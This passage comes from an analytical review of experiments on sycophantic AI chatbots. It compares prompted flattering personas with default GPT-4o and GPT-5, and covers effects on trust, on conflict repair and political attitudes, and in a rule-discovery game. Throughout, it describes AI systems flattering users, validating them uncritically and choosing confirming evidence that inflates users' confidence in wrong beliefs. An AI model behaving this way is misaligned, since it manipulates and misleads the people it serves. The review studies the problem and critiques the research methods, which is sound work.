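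To check the sycophantic bot against deployed models, Cheng and colleagues reused the conversations from the live experiment. At each turn, they gave default GPT-4o and GPT-5 the transcript up to that point and measured how often each model's replies endorsed the user. The published paper says that the sycophantic bot's endorsement rates match those of leading off-the-shelf systems. The earlier version more cautiously describes the default rates as functionally equivalent to the sycophantic bot's, or much closer to them than to the disapproving bot's. "Much closer" is a loose standard, since a default rate of 70% would be much closer to 95% than to 5%.

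Even so, when default GPT-4o and GPT-5 took an explicit position on ordinary, ambiguous conflicts, they also usually approved of the user. The check therefore addresses the reasonable worry that prompted flatterers approve of people whom a real assistant would criticize.

The endorsement rate doesn't show how often replies took an explicit position, because it leaves out every reply that the judge classed as implicit or neutral. On the advice requests, those were the majority. The shares below are calculated from the number of replies in each class, which the earlier version lists.

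| Replies to advice requests (%) | Explicitly affirm | Explicitly don't affirm | Neither | Endorsement rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 12.3 | 19.2 | 68.5 | 39.1 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 18.3 | 5.0 | 76.7 | 78.5 |
| GPT-4o | 19.4 | 1.8 | 78.8 | 91.3 |
| GPT-5 | 39.3 | 3.9 | 56.7 | 90.9 |

The default GPT-4o and GPT-5 models have almost the same endorsement rate, but GPT-5 explicitly affirmed users twice as often. A prompted bot could match their endorsement rate and affirm users far more often than either. If it affirmed the user in 95% of its replies and criticized them in the other 5%, its endorsement rate would be 95%, close to GPT-4o's, although GPT-4o explicitly affirmed users in only a fifth of its replies. These shares may well differ in live conversations, since participants were encouraged to ask the bot for a judgment. But the published match is compatible with the bot being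 considerably more sycophantic than the models it stood in for.

Cheng and colleagues had a good reason to leave out the ambiguous replies. When two trained annotators sorted replies into all four classes, they agreed only 49% of the time, and most of their disagreements were about whether a reply was implicitly affirming or neutral. They agreed 84% of the time on the explicit classes alone. The measure is reliable because it excludes replies that are hard to classify, but these include most of the default models' replies.

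The table also shows that GPT-5 differs from people mainly in approving more often, and GPT-4o mainly in objecting less often. Human advisers explicitly declined to affirm the user in 19% of cases and GPT-4o in under 2%, but their rates of explicit approval differed by only seven percentage points. For GPT-4o at least, the trained disposition consists largely of not criticizing. The live bot was prompted to do something more active, which was to hold a settled belief that the user had done nothing wrong.

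The persona may also be a poor match for the default models because its verdict was fixed before the participant typed anything, while theirs varied with the case. Their average endorsement rate fell from 87% on general advice to 51% on posts where readers had blamed the writer. On the harmful statements, rates ranged from 22% for one of the Qwen models to 71% for DeepSeek. Cheng and colleagues limited the live chats to ambiguous conflicts, where a fixed verdict makes the persona least different from the default models. If a participant had described something cruel, the persona with the same prompt would probably have given approval that many default models would withhold.

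The rule against suggesting actions matters because the experiment measured willingness to act. Default assistants often volunteer practical help. When a user in the measurement study planned to keep someone waiting for a video call without explanation, GPT-5 approved and then offered several ways to word the message. After a quarrel, a default model might approve of the user and still suggest a conciliatory text to the other person, but the sycophantic bot could do so only if the user raised the idea. The sycophantic bot encouraged people to consider the other person's perspective in fewer than 10% of its replies, far less often than the disapproving bot. Cheng and colleagues suggest that this may be how it reduced willingness to make amends. If so, the sycophantic bot should encourage this as often as a default model does, but the researchers compared only the two experimental bots' rates.

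Reusing transcripts comes close to the test needed to support the argument for interchangeability, because it tests whether two models would respond alike at the same point in a conversation. But the experimental bots wrote all the earlier replies in each transcript, and a default model that appears to have sided with the user five times may do so a sixth time to stay consistent. The check used 804 conversations, about as many as the whole experiment produced, so roughly half probably came from the disapproving bot, whose replies would push the default model in the opposite direction. Only the first reply after the user describes the conflict is free of this influence. Using conversations that default GPT-4o held with participants from the start would have avoided the problem.

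There is also a little evidence on how subtle the sycophancy was. When participants described their impressions of the bot, 7% of those who had talked to the sycophantic one called it objective or unbiased, as did 8% of those who had talked to the disapproving one. So at least some people did not notice that the sycophantic bot would have taken their side whatever they told it. The similarity between the two percentages is weaker evidence about how noticeable the flattery was, because the disapproving bot was just as one-sided and few people in either group mentioned objectivity at all.

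### The missing neutral arm

Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, object to the comparison arm. They point out that Cheng and colleagues compared a sycophantic bot with an anti-sycophantic one, so the experiment does not identify the effect of talking to an AI relative to deciding without one. The difference between the two bots is the sum of two unknown quantities:

sycophantic − disapproving = (sycophantic − no chat) + (no chat − disapproving)

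The published figures imply that people rated themselves at about 4.2 out of 7 for being in the right after talking to the disapproving bot and 5.2 after talking to the sycophantic one. Participants gave these ratings only after the chat, so the data cannot show how much each bot changed their views. If people who had talked to nobody would also have given 5.2, the disapproving bot accounts for the whole difference, and if they would have given 4.2, the sycophantic bot does. The paper's statement that sycophantic AI "reduced" willingness to repair relationships is therefore stronger than the evidence, which shows only that willingness was lower after approval than after disapproval.

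The disapproving bot is also a prompted persona, and it is unlike any commonly used assistant. Default GPT-4o almost never told advice seekers that they were wrong. Even if the sycophantic bot perfectly matched a default model, the experiment would estimate the effect of switching from that model to a bot that constantly criticizes users, and few people face that choice.

Cheng and colleagues did consider a neutral arm, but they found that people often took "neutral" replies as implicit approval. This is plausible when someone has just given a one-sided account of a quarrel and the listener raises no objection. A neutral bot might therefore have acted as a weaker sycophantic bot, and comparing the two would have understated the effect of approval. In the vignettes, the critical reply also agreed with most readers of the original post, so it fairly represents the advice a stranger would have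 given. This defense doesn't apply to the live chat, because nobody judged the participants' real conflicts, and the researchers had chosen kinds of conflict in which blanket condemnation would often be as unwarranted as blanket approval.

Conlon and Schwardmann ask for a comparison with a group that has no chat. The difficulty with neutral replies doesn't rule this out, but the comparison would answer a different question. A conversation with an AI gives people information and time to reflect as well as approval, and in their experiment on economic decisions, a sycophantic default chatbot moved people away from their initial leanings. A researcher who wants to know whether people should consult an assistant needs the no-chat group. If a developer is deciding how much an existing assistant should agree with its users, the relevant comparison is between the default and another version.

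A large share of default models' replies are noncommittal, and the endorsement rate doesn't count them. If people read these replies as approval, GPT-4o's users may come away feeling vindicated by them. Default models could then affect people nearly as much as the prompted bot did, even though they say "you were right" far less often. Cheng and colleagues' data cannot show whether this happens, because no participant in the live experiment talked to a default model.

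### Sycophantic, neutral and challenging bots over three weeks

In May 2026, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, including Cheng and Lee, published experiments with a neutral arm. Their paper, *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying Over Time*, reports five studies with 3,075 people, again using GPT-4o. They define sycophancy as actively affirming the user's views and reasoning, and they wanted to separate the effect of affirmation from the effect of not being challenged.

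The researchers made the sycophantic bot with a single system prompt. The neutral bot took two steps, because GPT-4o tends to affirm users even without being told to. GPT-4o first wrote a reply under a prompt that specified no stance, and a second call removed any validating language. The challenging bot used the neutral bot's prompt plus a hidden exchange, placed before the conversation, in which a user asks the model to point out flaws and contradictions. All three bots had the same instructions on tone and formatting.

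Ibrahim and colleagues tested the bots before the studies, had a language model rate a sample of the actual conversations, and asked participants how much their bot had validated or challenged them. These checks support the claim that the three bots differed as intended. But a bot could pass them all while being much more sycophantic than any deployed assistant, so they do not replace Cheng and colleagues' comparison with default models.

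In the longest study, 1,364 people either talked to one of the three bots in 12 sessions over three weeks or had no AI conversations. The researchers chose topics in which the user had done or was considering something possibly unwise, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. The bots had no memory of earlier sessions. The table gives the main results of the studies comparing the sycophantic and neutral bots. Cohen's d is the difference between two groups divided by the spread of individual answers, and values around 0.2 are conventionally called small.

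| Sycophantic compared with neutral bot | Cohen's d | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Esteem support from the bot, one chat (N = 391) | 0.73 | Yes |
| Emotional support from the bot, one chat (N = 391) | 0.54 | Yes |
| Informational support from the bot, one chat (N = 391) | 0.07 | No |
| Expected effort to be understood by a confidant, one chat (N = 592) | 0.18 | Yes |
| Narrower gap between asking close others and asking the bot for advice, three weeks | 0.19 | Yes |
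| Lower satisfaction with social interactions, three weeks | 0.20 | Yes |
| Time spent with other people, three weeks | −0.03 | No |
| Intellectual humility, three weeks | 0.01 | No |

The effects were moderate to large on how people saw the bot, but small or absent on the rest of their lives. Satisfaction with real-world social interactions averaged 5.51 out of 7 in the sycophantic group and 5.70 in the neutral group. The researchers preregistered this outcome as exploratory, so it needs replication more than the others do. In a separate study, 500 people briefly tried all three bots without labels, and 54.6% chose to continue with the sycophantic one, compared with the third expected by chance.

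Over the three weeks, people who talked to the sycophantic bot felt more certain of their views than people who talked to the challenging bot, but not significantly more certain than people who talked to the neutral one. Without the neutral bot for comparison, the researchers would have concluded that sycophancy makes people more certain of their views.

Ibrahim and colleagues also ran an experiment with 1,099 people that comes closer to Cheng and colleagues' subject. After a single conversation about a conflict, users of the sycophantic bot did not blame the other person more than users of the neutral bot did, and they were no less willing to take that person's perspective. This does not contradict the live-chat results, because blaming someone else isn't the same as feeling in the right or refusing to apologize. But it makes it more likely that the disapproving bot produced a good part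 of the difference Cheng and colleagues found. The other explanation, which Cheng and colleagues had already offered, is that people hear approval in a neutral reply. In that case, both of Ibrahim and colleagues' bots may have encouraged users to think well of themselves.

A group with no AI conversations could help decide between these explanations. The three-week study had one, but its members completed only the first and last surveys, so they provide no comparison for outcomes that the researchers tracked weekly, including social satisfaction and the preference for AI advice. A group that used default GPT-4o would have been just as informative, and the researchers had most of what they needed for it. For each of the neutral bot's replies, GPT-4o first wrote a draft with no instruction about whose side to take, and the second step then removed the validation. The draft was close to what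 an ordinary user would have received, but participants saw only the edited version.

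## Trust in flattering assistants: obvious and subtle personas

A chatbot's flattery may raise people's trust in it unless they notice the flattery, in which case it may lower their trust. Whether an experiment finds that sycophancy raises or lowers trust could therefore depend on how obvious the prompted persona is. *Flattering to Deceive* (Carro, 2024) found that sycophancy lowered trust, whereas participants in Cheng and colleagues' live chats trusted the sycophantic bot more.

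### A chatbot that agreed with every guess

Carro gave 50 people standard ChatGPT and another 50 a custom version instructed to be "excessively agreeable", to "never contradict or correct the user" and to keep a "positive, enthusiastic" tone. Everyone answered three factual questions, such as which month Napoleon died in. Participants gave a first answer to each question and then a final one. In between, they had to consult the chatbot on the first question but could choose whether to do so on the other two. They were not allowed to look anything up. After each question, Carro showed the correct answer to half of each group.

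Carro measured trust through participants' behavior and a questionnaire they filled in before and after the task. Of the 50 people with standard ChatGPT, 47 consulted it and followed its answer on all three questions, compared with 29 of the 50 with the sycophantic version. Questionnaire scores rose among users of standard ChatGPT. Among users of the sycophantic version, they fell significantly for people who had seen the correct answers (p = 0.0016) but not for people who hadn't (p = 0.26).

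The behavioral measure is hard to interpret because the sycophantic bot endorsed whatever answer a participant proposed, so following its advice usually meant keeping one's own guess. Sixteen of the people who never saw the correct answers followed the bot throughout, yet 15 of the 16 described its responses as neither reliable nor accurate. They may have followed it because doing so let them keep their own answers.

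Many participants also noticed something odd about the chatbot. Some blamed the customized version or the prompt Carro had told them to enter. When asked whether they would use language models again, 38% said they would under different conditions, such as with standard ChatGPT. These people thought they were judging an altered product, so their distrust may not extend to an ordinary assistant that flatters them. Carro calls the bot's agreement "highly exaggerated" and acknowledges that the experiment can't separate the effect of the bot's tone from that of what it said.

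The comparison group also limits the conclusion, because it used standard ChatGPT, which has sycophantic tendencies of its own. People trusted an exaggerated flatterer less than a deployed assistant, but this doesn't establish that they distrust the amount of sycophancy that training produces.

### Obvious flattery or obvious errors?

Carro's participants may have lost trust because the bot was wrong, not because it flattered them. To test this, Carro revealed the answers to only half of them. Self-reported trust fell significantly only among those who could see the errors, which fits this explanation. But a significant result in one subgroup and a nonsignificant one in another don't establish that the two differ, and the behavioral results suggest that flattery itself reduced trust. If the subgroups had 25 members each, 16 (64%) of those who never saw the answers followed the sycophantic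 bot throughout, well below the 94% for standard ChatGPT. Twelve of those 16 said they doubted the bot because it kept agreeing with them.

Users don't always detect a sycophantic assistant, even on a factual task. In *Invisible Saboteurs*, Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues (2025) asked 24 students to repair two faulty machine-learning programs, one with a sycophantic chatbot and one with a less sycophantic chatbot. Both chatbots were versions of GPT-4.1 and received a list of the student's apparent misconceptions, inferred by another model, but only the sycophantic one was instructed to validate them. Students achieved 49% of the possible improvement in their program's performance with the less sycophantic chatbot and only 5% with the sycophantic one, but rated the two about equally helpful, reliable and enjoyable.

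In interviews afterwards, 17 of the 24 students described no sycophancy-related difference between the bots. Some noticed that one was less useful but blamed their own questions. The study is small, and a nonsignificant difference in ratings doesn't prove that trust was equal, but the study does show that a prompted persona can be wrong, harmful and still hard to notice. The students were novices who couldn't easily recognize bad advice, and the sycophantic bot did more than praise their guesses. In one case it responded to a student's mistaken idea with code irrelevant to the real problem, and the student spent several turns trying to get the code to run.

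Some of the disagreement between studies comes from what they compare the sycophantic assistant with. In Naveed and Fain's policy discussions, extra sycophancy did not significantly raise satisfaction or trust above the default model's level. Average trust was 4.26 out of 5 for the default model and 3.73 for the objective persona, which participants also found less respectful than any of the other three assistants.

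| Study | Task | Compared with | Trust in the sycophantic bot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carro | Factual questions | Default model | Lower |
| Bo and colleagues | Repairing programs | Same model without the sycophantic instruction | No significant difference in reliability ratings |
| Naveed and Fain | Policy opinions | Default model | No significant difference |
| Cheng and colleagues | Personal conflicts | Disapproving bot | Higher |

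A different comparison condition might turn a rise in trust into no difference, but it doesn't readily explain the fall in trust that Carro found. A blatant prompt doesn't explain the fall by itself either. Naveed and Fain's hard persona had an equally extreme instruction never to say the user was wrong, and trust did not fall significantly below the default. Their participants were discussing opinions, where agreement is normal, while Carro's had asked for a fact and got their own guess back with praise. Most likely, obviousness depends on the persona and the task together, and people see through constant agreement most easily when they came for information that they lack and the chatbot should have.

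Many everyday tasks don't provide that signal. In Naveed and Fain's other experiment, 198 people revised emails with feedback from one of the four personas. Drafts graded by a language model improved by an average of 0.24 to 0.34 points on a five-point scale, and final quality did not differ significantly between personas, so participants could not have told from the result that the feedback had been too kind.

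### Agreement with and without compliments

Carro's instructions combined agreement with praise. Sun and Wang (2025), in *Be Friendly, Not Friends*, varied the two separately in an experiment with 224 people who discussed self-driving cars with GPT-4o. The prompts made the bot either side with the user or keep presenting pros and cons, and made its tone either warm and complimentary or neutral and professional. Participants then rated how authentic the bot seemed, on items such as whether it was "pretending something just to please its users".

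| Perceived authenticity (1–7) | Sides with the user | Stays balanced |
|---|---|---|
| Complimentary | 3.55 | 4.03 |
| Neutral | 4.09 | 3.71 |

Agreement made the complimentary bot seem less authentic and the neutral bot seem more authentic. This interaction was statistically significant but modest (p = 0.033). The evidence on trust is less direct. It comes from Sun and Wang's mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect passes through an intermediate variable. They found that agreement lowered trust in the complimentary bot and raised it in the neutral bot by changing how authentic each seemed. Compliments also separately increased trust by making the bot seem more like a social presence.

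The comments show the difference between obvious and subtle sycophancy. Twenty-six people expressed skepticism about the bot that both agreed with and complimented them, nearly half its users if the four groups were equal in size. One compared it to a "yes man". A user of the neutral, agreeing bot thought it agreed because the user was "making good points". An experimenter who wants subtle sycophancy might therefore start by removing the praise and keeping the agreement.

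However, strong instructions don't guarantee that participants will find a persona obvious. Sun and Wang wrote their prompts to maximize the contrast, but participants rated the complimentary bots only slightly more complimentary than the neutral ones, at 4.97 and 4.81 out of 7. They rated how far the bot adapted to the user at 4.58 for the bots prompted to agree and 4.01 for the others.

How much a mismatch in subtlety matters also depends on the outcome being measured. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) measured both people's perceptions of the chatbot (trust and objectivity) and its influence on them (how right they felt in a conflict and whether they intended to repair the relationship). As the title indicates, labels changed the perceptions but not the influence. An experiment with an overly obvious persona may therefore produce wrong results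 about trust but roughly correct results about people's judgments of their own behavior.

### The Social Sycophancy Scale

To compare how sycophantic two chatbots seem, researchers need a common measure. Rehani, Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues (2026), in *The Social Sycophancy Scale*, developed one for conversations that have no correct answer. Readers of a conversation rate the chatbot from 1 to 5 on eight items, which cover three facets:

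- Uncritical agreement is supporting the user's viewpoint without disagreeing or questioning assumptions.
- Obsequiousness is excessive flattery, eagerness to please and trying to get into the user's good graces.
- Excitement is enthusiasm about the conversation and about engaging with the user.

The researchers began by testing 30 candidate items on 291 people, who read conversations with a neutral chatbot or one of three chatbots instructed to show empathy. Two items about disagreement were unusable because the chatbots hardly ever disagreed. The second study, with another 291 people, used conversations with bots prompted either to agree and flatter or to challenge the user. The researchers identified the three facets using factor analysis, which groups items that people tend to rate alike. A third study, with 295 people, broadly confirmed this structure. In the fourth, three language models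 applied the scale to 838 conversations, and their ratings also distinguished the two kinds of bot.

| Second study | Prompted to flatter | Prompted to challenge | Correlation with trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncritical agreement | 4.46 | 2.70 | −0.01 |
| Obsequiousness | 3.82 | 2.17 | −0.26 |
| Excitement | 3.93 | 3.51 | 0.24 |
| Whole scale | 4.09 | 2.70 | −0.08 |

The last column helps explain why experiments on trust disagree. Readers trusted obsequious bots less and excited bots more, while agreement alone was unrelated to trust. Two personas with the same total score could therefore have opposite effects on trust, so a researcher who matches a persona to a default model should match each facet. These are only correlations, though, and a reader who already disliked a bot may have rated it both obsequious and untrustworthy.

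### Can the scale detect milder sycophancy?

Rehani and colleagues treated the difference between their two prompts as the ground truth for testing their scale. Their results show that the scale can distinguish a flatterer from a challenger, but a default model probably falls somewhere in between, and the main results include no scores for one. The closest case is the neutral chatbot in the first study, which readers rated on the earlier set of items.

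Detecting a small difference depends partly on sample size. Individual ratings in the second study had a standard deviation of about 0.6, so a researcher would need only about three ratings of each bot for an 80% chance of detecting the 1.39-point gap between the two at the usual 5% significance level. Detecting a 0.2-point difference between a prompted persona and a default model would take about 140 ratings of each. The scale could therefore detect mild differences if enough people rated enough conversations.

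More ratings won't help if the scale responds to something other than sycophancy. *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy* (2026) rewrote human replies to sound more receptive without changing their conclusions, and scores on common indicators of social sycophancy went up. The four indicators it tested did not include the excitement items used here, but these items seem open to the same problem, because a lively assistant can be enthusiastic and still disagree. This confusion hardly matters when comparing extreme bots, but it could account for most of a 0.2-point difference.

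Another problem with automated ratings is that they can reach the top of the scale. GPT-4 gave the flattering bots an average of 4.91 out of 5 overall and 4.98 for obsequiousness, so it could hardly have scored an even cruder persona higher. Conlon and Schwardmann did rate default conversations, using a language model and separate nine-point scales for flattery and agreement, and GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 scored on the sycophantic side of both. Ratings can therefore detect sycophancy in default models, but nobody has shown that the five-point scale measures it accurately.

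### How people notice flattery in ordinary use

Participants in an experiment usually have one short conversation, while users of a deployed assistant have months to learn how it behaves. Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana (2026), in *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI*, collected 3,600 posts and about 140,000 comments written on the Reddit forum r/ChatGPT between July and December 2025. Some users recognized sycophancy from stock phrases, such as praise for an ordinary question. Others tested the chatbot with ideas they knew to be bad, or compared its replies with those of other models, search results or books. Some also noticed when the chatbot reversed its position after they reworded a question.

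Only the stock phrases are easy to spot in a single conversation. The other methods require outside knowledge, another source or repeated questions, and Carro's rules excluded other sources. A persona whose agreement goes unnoticed for ten minutes might therefore become obvious to regular users. But regular users can also learn to ignore praise. One Reddit user skipped the compliments and read only the substance of each reply, which a first-time participant may not do. The forum posts come from people who chose to write about the subject, so they show how some users detect sycophancy but not what share of users do.

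### Checking how noticeable a persona is

A subtlety check should begin with blind ratings of prompted and default conversations. Raters should see both kinds unlabeled and in random order, then judge which chatbot seems more sycophantic and whether either seems to be following an instruction to flatter. If they can't tell the two apart, they will pick the prompted chatbot as more sycophantic about half the time. The default conversations should come from the product the study is about, because a model can behave differently in a consumer chat interface than through the programming interface researchers normally use. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) compared replies from the two.

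At least some of the raters should be people, because an automated rater can miss cues that a person would see. Bo and colleagues had GPT-4o compare their two bots blind on open-ended questions, where the bots were supposed to behave alike. GPT-4o rated the sycophantic bot more validating 55% of the time and the other 43%, which was not a significant difference. On a small subset of the same questions, a human expert chose the sycophantic bot 63% of the time and the other 3%.

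Researchers should ask participants what they noticed as well as using blind raters, because an onlooker may spot flattery that its target takes for fair comment. They should ask after measuring trust and the other outcomes, so that the questions don't affect those measurements. The first question should be open, as in Bo and colleagues' interviews, which didn't hint that the bots differed. Researchers can then ask directly whether the chatbot flattered the participant and whether someone had instructed it to. They should also put the same questions to people who used the default model. If 30% of the persona's users report flattery, the persona is conspicuous when only 5% of default users do, and well matched when 28% do.

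The sample has to be large enough for that comparison. Seven of Bo and colleagues' 24 students noticed the sycophancy, which is compatible with a true rate of about 15% to 49%. Researchers should also keep the people who noticed in the main analysis. Noticing happens after random assignment and may depend on a person's skepticism or knowledge, so removing those people from the persona group could leave a more trusting group to compare with everyone who used the default. Carro excluded people whose custom chatbot had dropped its persona and given accurate answers, which carries a similar risk.

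## Political opinions and rule discovery: an unprompted chatbot beside the prompted ones

Researchers who worry that a persona may misrepresent deployed assistants can have some participants talk to the default model. That group shows the effect of the trained disposition directly, and comparing it with the prompted group shows how far the persona overstates or understates that effect. Two papers on sycophancy included such a group, and their results seem to conflict. In conversations about politics, a validating persona changed people's opinions while the default model had no detectable effect. In a guessing game, people who used the default model did about as badly as those who used the sycophantic personas.

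### Four chatbots and gun control

Rathje, Ye and colleagues ran three experiments with 3,285 people in total (*Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, 2025). Hedrih (2026) describes the design in *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"*. In the first experiment, 1,083 Americans had a short conversation with GPT-4o. One group discussed gun control with the unprompted model. A second group's chatbot was instructed to validate their perspective, and a third group's was instructed to question their beliefs and open them to other views. The control group talked to the chatbot about owning dogs and cats. Before and after the conversation, everyone rated their support for gun control and how certain they were.

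The second experiment repeated this with 1,019 people, GPT-5 and three other topics: abortion, immigration and universal healthcare. The third, with 1,183 people, used GPT-5, Claude and Gemini. It had no unprompted chatbot, and it split the validating and challenging chatbots into versions that supplied facts and versions that didn't.

The conversation about pets is a useful control because participants still chat with an AI, but not about politics. Cheng and colleagues' live chats about personal conflicts lacked this neutral baseline. Iyer (2025) reports the main effects from the first experiment in *What Research Says About 'AI Sycophancy'*. The validating persona made attitudes 2.68 percentage points more extreme and raised certainty by 4.04 points. The challenging persona made attitudes 2.28 points less extreme than in the control group. With only the two prompted bots, the researchers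 would have found a 4.96-point gap in extremity and might have attributed all of it to sycophancy, although the challenging bot produced 46% of it.

The unprompted model did not significantly increase extremity, which the researchers had not expected. Conlon and Schwardmann likewise summarize the political experiments as showing that standard models had no effect, while explicitly sycophantic or anti-sycophantic ones sometimes shifted people's reported attitudes. On this outcome, the default model resembled the control rather than the sycophantic persona.

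Participants who talked to the validating chatbots also became more inclined to see themselves as better than average on traits such as intelligence and empathy. They considered these chatbots unbiased and the challenging ones highly biased. Carro's participants had distrusted a bot that endorsed their guesses about historical facts, but people discussing politics apparently took agreement as a sign of fairness. The validating persona's bias was therefore fairly hard to notice, even though its effect on opinions was stronger than any the researchers detected from the default chatbot.

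### How much the null result rules out

Iyer concludes that the default model "did not behave like a sycophantic chatbot" in this experiment. This conclusion goes further than the result, which concerns participants' attitudes, not the model's replies. GPT-4o could have flattered people without changing their minds about guns. *AI Pandering*, an audit mainly of ChatGPT, documents the chatbot adopting users' political framing, which it can do without making anyone's position more extreme.

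A nonsignificant effect may also be larger than zero. Suppose the validating persona's 2.68-point effect had a p-value of 0.01. Its standard error would then be 2.68 / 2.58, or about 1.04 points, and with equal groups the default model's would be similar. Any estimate below about 2 points would be nonsignificant, so the default model could have shown about three quarters of the persona's effect without reaching significance. If its estimate had been 1 point, it would not have differed significantly from either the control or the persona.

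A default arm will probably have a smaller effect than a persona arm, so it needs more participants. Under the same assumption, an 80% chance of detecting an effect half the size of the persona's would require nearly 1,300 people in each of the two groups compared. The first experiment had about 270 per group. Researchers should also compare the default directly with the persona, not just each of them with the control.

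### Selected facts and validation

In the third experiment, the validating chatbot led to more extreme attitudes than the challenging one only when the chatbots supplied facts. People's enjoyment, by contrast, depended on validation. The researchers concluded that sycophantic chatbots make people more extreme and certain mainly by presenting one side's facts.

How well a persona stands in for the default model therefore depends on the outcome being studied. A persona used to study political opinions has to select facts as the default model does, while one used to study enjoyment has to be about as validating as the default model. A default model that was warm but gave the facts on both sides could be pleasant to talk to without changing opinions. That would explain the null result for GPT-4o, but the third experiment had no default arm, so it did not test this explanation.

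### A guessing game with chosen examples

In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, Batista and Griffiths (2026) studied the selection of evidence by adapting an experiment that the psychologist Peter Wason published in 1960. Wason told people that the triple 2-4-6 fitted a hidden rule and let them test other triples. Many guessed "even numbers increasing by two", tried examples such as 8-10-12 and learned that these fitted too. The real rule was just "increasing numbers", which people could have discovered by testing triples that broke the rule they had guessed.

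In the new version, the rule was that all three numbers must be even. The 557 participants played three rounds, the first with 2-4-6 and the other two with triples chosen by a chatbot running GPT-5.1. After seeing each triple, participants stated their best guess at the rule and rated from 0 to 100 how likely it was to be correct. A guess counted as correct only if its only requirement was that all the numbers be even.

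| Arm | How the chatbot behaved | Found the rule (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Random | Showed even triples from a fixed list | 29.5 |
| Disconfirming | Chose even triples that broke the participant's rule | 14.1 |
| Agreeable | Enthusiastically validated the participant, with no instruction about triples | 11.8 |
| Confirming | Chose even triples that fitted the participant's rule | 8.4 |
| Default | Ran the game, with no instruction about triples or validation | 5.9 |

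Someone who guessed "increases by 2" might see 8-10-12 from the confirming persona and 2-8-14 from the disconfirming one. Both sequences fit the true rule, so the confirming persona could mislead people without showing them any false examples.

Participants' confidence also changed between the first and third rounds. It rose by an average of 9.5 points with the confirming persona and 5.4 with the default model, but fell by 20.6 with the disconfirming persona and 56.8 with the random triples. Most people who saw random triples still failed to find the rule, but they had learned that their first idea was wrong.

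In the random arm, 16.1% of people gave no final confidence rating, compared with 1.8% in the confirming arm. This uneven dropout could have distorted the results, but it can't account for the difference in discovery between the random and default arms. The published percentages and the total of 504 final guesses imply that 28 of 95 people found the rule in the random arm and 6 of 101 in the default arm. If each arm began with about 111 people and everyone who left would have failed, the rates would still be about 25% and 5%.

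The difference between the default and disconfirming arms is less certain. Batista and Griffiths report it as significant (p = 0.043) on a one-sided test they had planned in advance, but the two-sided 95% confidence interval just includes zero. The confirming and disconfirming personas did not differ significantly in discovery (p = 0.143).

### Why matching examples make a rational person confident

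Batista and Griffiths model the user as a Bayesian, someone who revises beliefs exactly as probability theory requires. The user's only mistake is to assume that the chatbot draws its examples from the real world, when it draws them to fit whatever the user has just said. This explains the results without assuming that people are gullible or want to be right.

A simplified version of the game shows how this works. Suppose a participant sees 2-4-6 and gives a 70% probability to the narrow rule, "even numbers increasing by two", and 30% to the true rule, "any even numbers". Every triple that fits the narrow rule increases by two. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose one in five of the triples that fit the true rule also increases by two.

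The participant states the narrow rule, and the chatbot responds with a matching triple, 8-10-12. By Bayes' rule, the probability of the narrow rule becomes

0.70 × 1 / (0.70 × 1 + 0.30 × 0.2) = 0.92

After a second matching triple, the calculated probability that the guess is right is 0.98. This calculation is correct if the chatbot picked the triples without regard to the guess, because two matches in a row would then be unlikely under the true rule. But this chatbot would have shown matching triples whichever rule was true, so they are not evidence for either rule.

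An unbiased chatbot would draw its triples from those that fit the true rule. Four times out of five, the next triple would break the narrow rule and eliminate it. The probability that two triples in a row would fit the narrow rule is 0.2 × 0.2, or 4%.

The general argument has the same structure. Write h for a possible rule and d₁, d₂ and so on for the examples. A Bayesian's belief in each rule after n examples satisfies

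log p(h | all examples) = log p(h | first example) + log p(d₁ | h) + … + log p(dₙ | h) + constant

The constant is the same for every rule. As examples accumulate, the sum of the log p(d | h) terms comes to outweigh the starting belief. If the examples come from the real process, the sum is highest for the true rule, provided the user has considered it, because the examples are least surprising on average under that rule. If the chatbot draws the examples from the user's own guess, the sum is highest for that guess, and the user becomes ever more certain of it.

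Batista and Griffiths also prove that, averaged over many users, such a chatbot brings beliefs no closer to the truth. They assume that people state each rule as often as their beliefs give it probability. In the example, 70% of users state the narrow rule and end up at 0.92 after one triple. The other 30% state the true rule and receive triples that fit it. A fifth of those triples happen to increase by two, which also takes the user to 0.92, and the rest reduce the probability of the narrow rule to zero. The average is

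0.70 × 0.92 + 0.30 × 0.2 × 0.92 + 0.30 × 0.8 × 0 = 0.70

which is where it started. If everyone keeps the rule they first stated and the conversation continues, 70% of users become almost certain of the wrong rule and 30% of the right one. Each person feels that the evidence has settled the matter, but the proportion who are right has not changed.

The argument holds only if the user doesn't know how the chatbot picks its examples. A participant who knew that the chatbot would show a matching triple whichever rule was true would see that the triple is equally likely under either rule, and their belief would stay at 0.70. Conlon and Schwardmann use similar reasoning to explain why sycophantic advice need not distort economic choices. Participants in the guessing game had little reason to be suspicious, since they had been invited to discover a rule with the chatbot's help.

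*Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) uses a related model to study people who become dangerously confident in outlandish beliefs after long conversations. United Nations University's *The Echo Chamber in Your Pocket* describes a loop in which the chatbot affirms a hunch, the user returns with a bolder version, and the chatbot affirms that too. The guessing game had only two new triples, which left little room for such escalation.

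### Which persona the default model resembled

The default model's discovery rate was closest to the confirming persona's, at 2.5 points lower, and was 5.8 points lower than the agreeable persona's. At face value, telling the model which evidence to show reproduced the default better than telling it to validate the user. Many researchers would use the second kind of prompt to make a chatbot sycophantic. Batista and Griffiths modeled their agreeable persona on the one used by Rathje and colleagues.

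There are too few data to support that ranking. The percentages imply that 6 of 101 people found the rule with the default model and 12 of 102 with the agreeable persona. Batista and Griffiths report no test of this difference, but Fisher's exact test, which suits small counts, gives p = 0.22. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about 2 percentage points in favor of the default model to 14 in favor of the agreeable persona. Detecting a true difference of this size with 80% probability would take about 360 people in each group.

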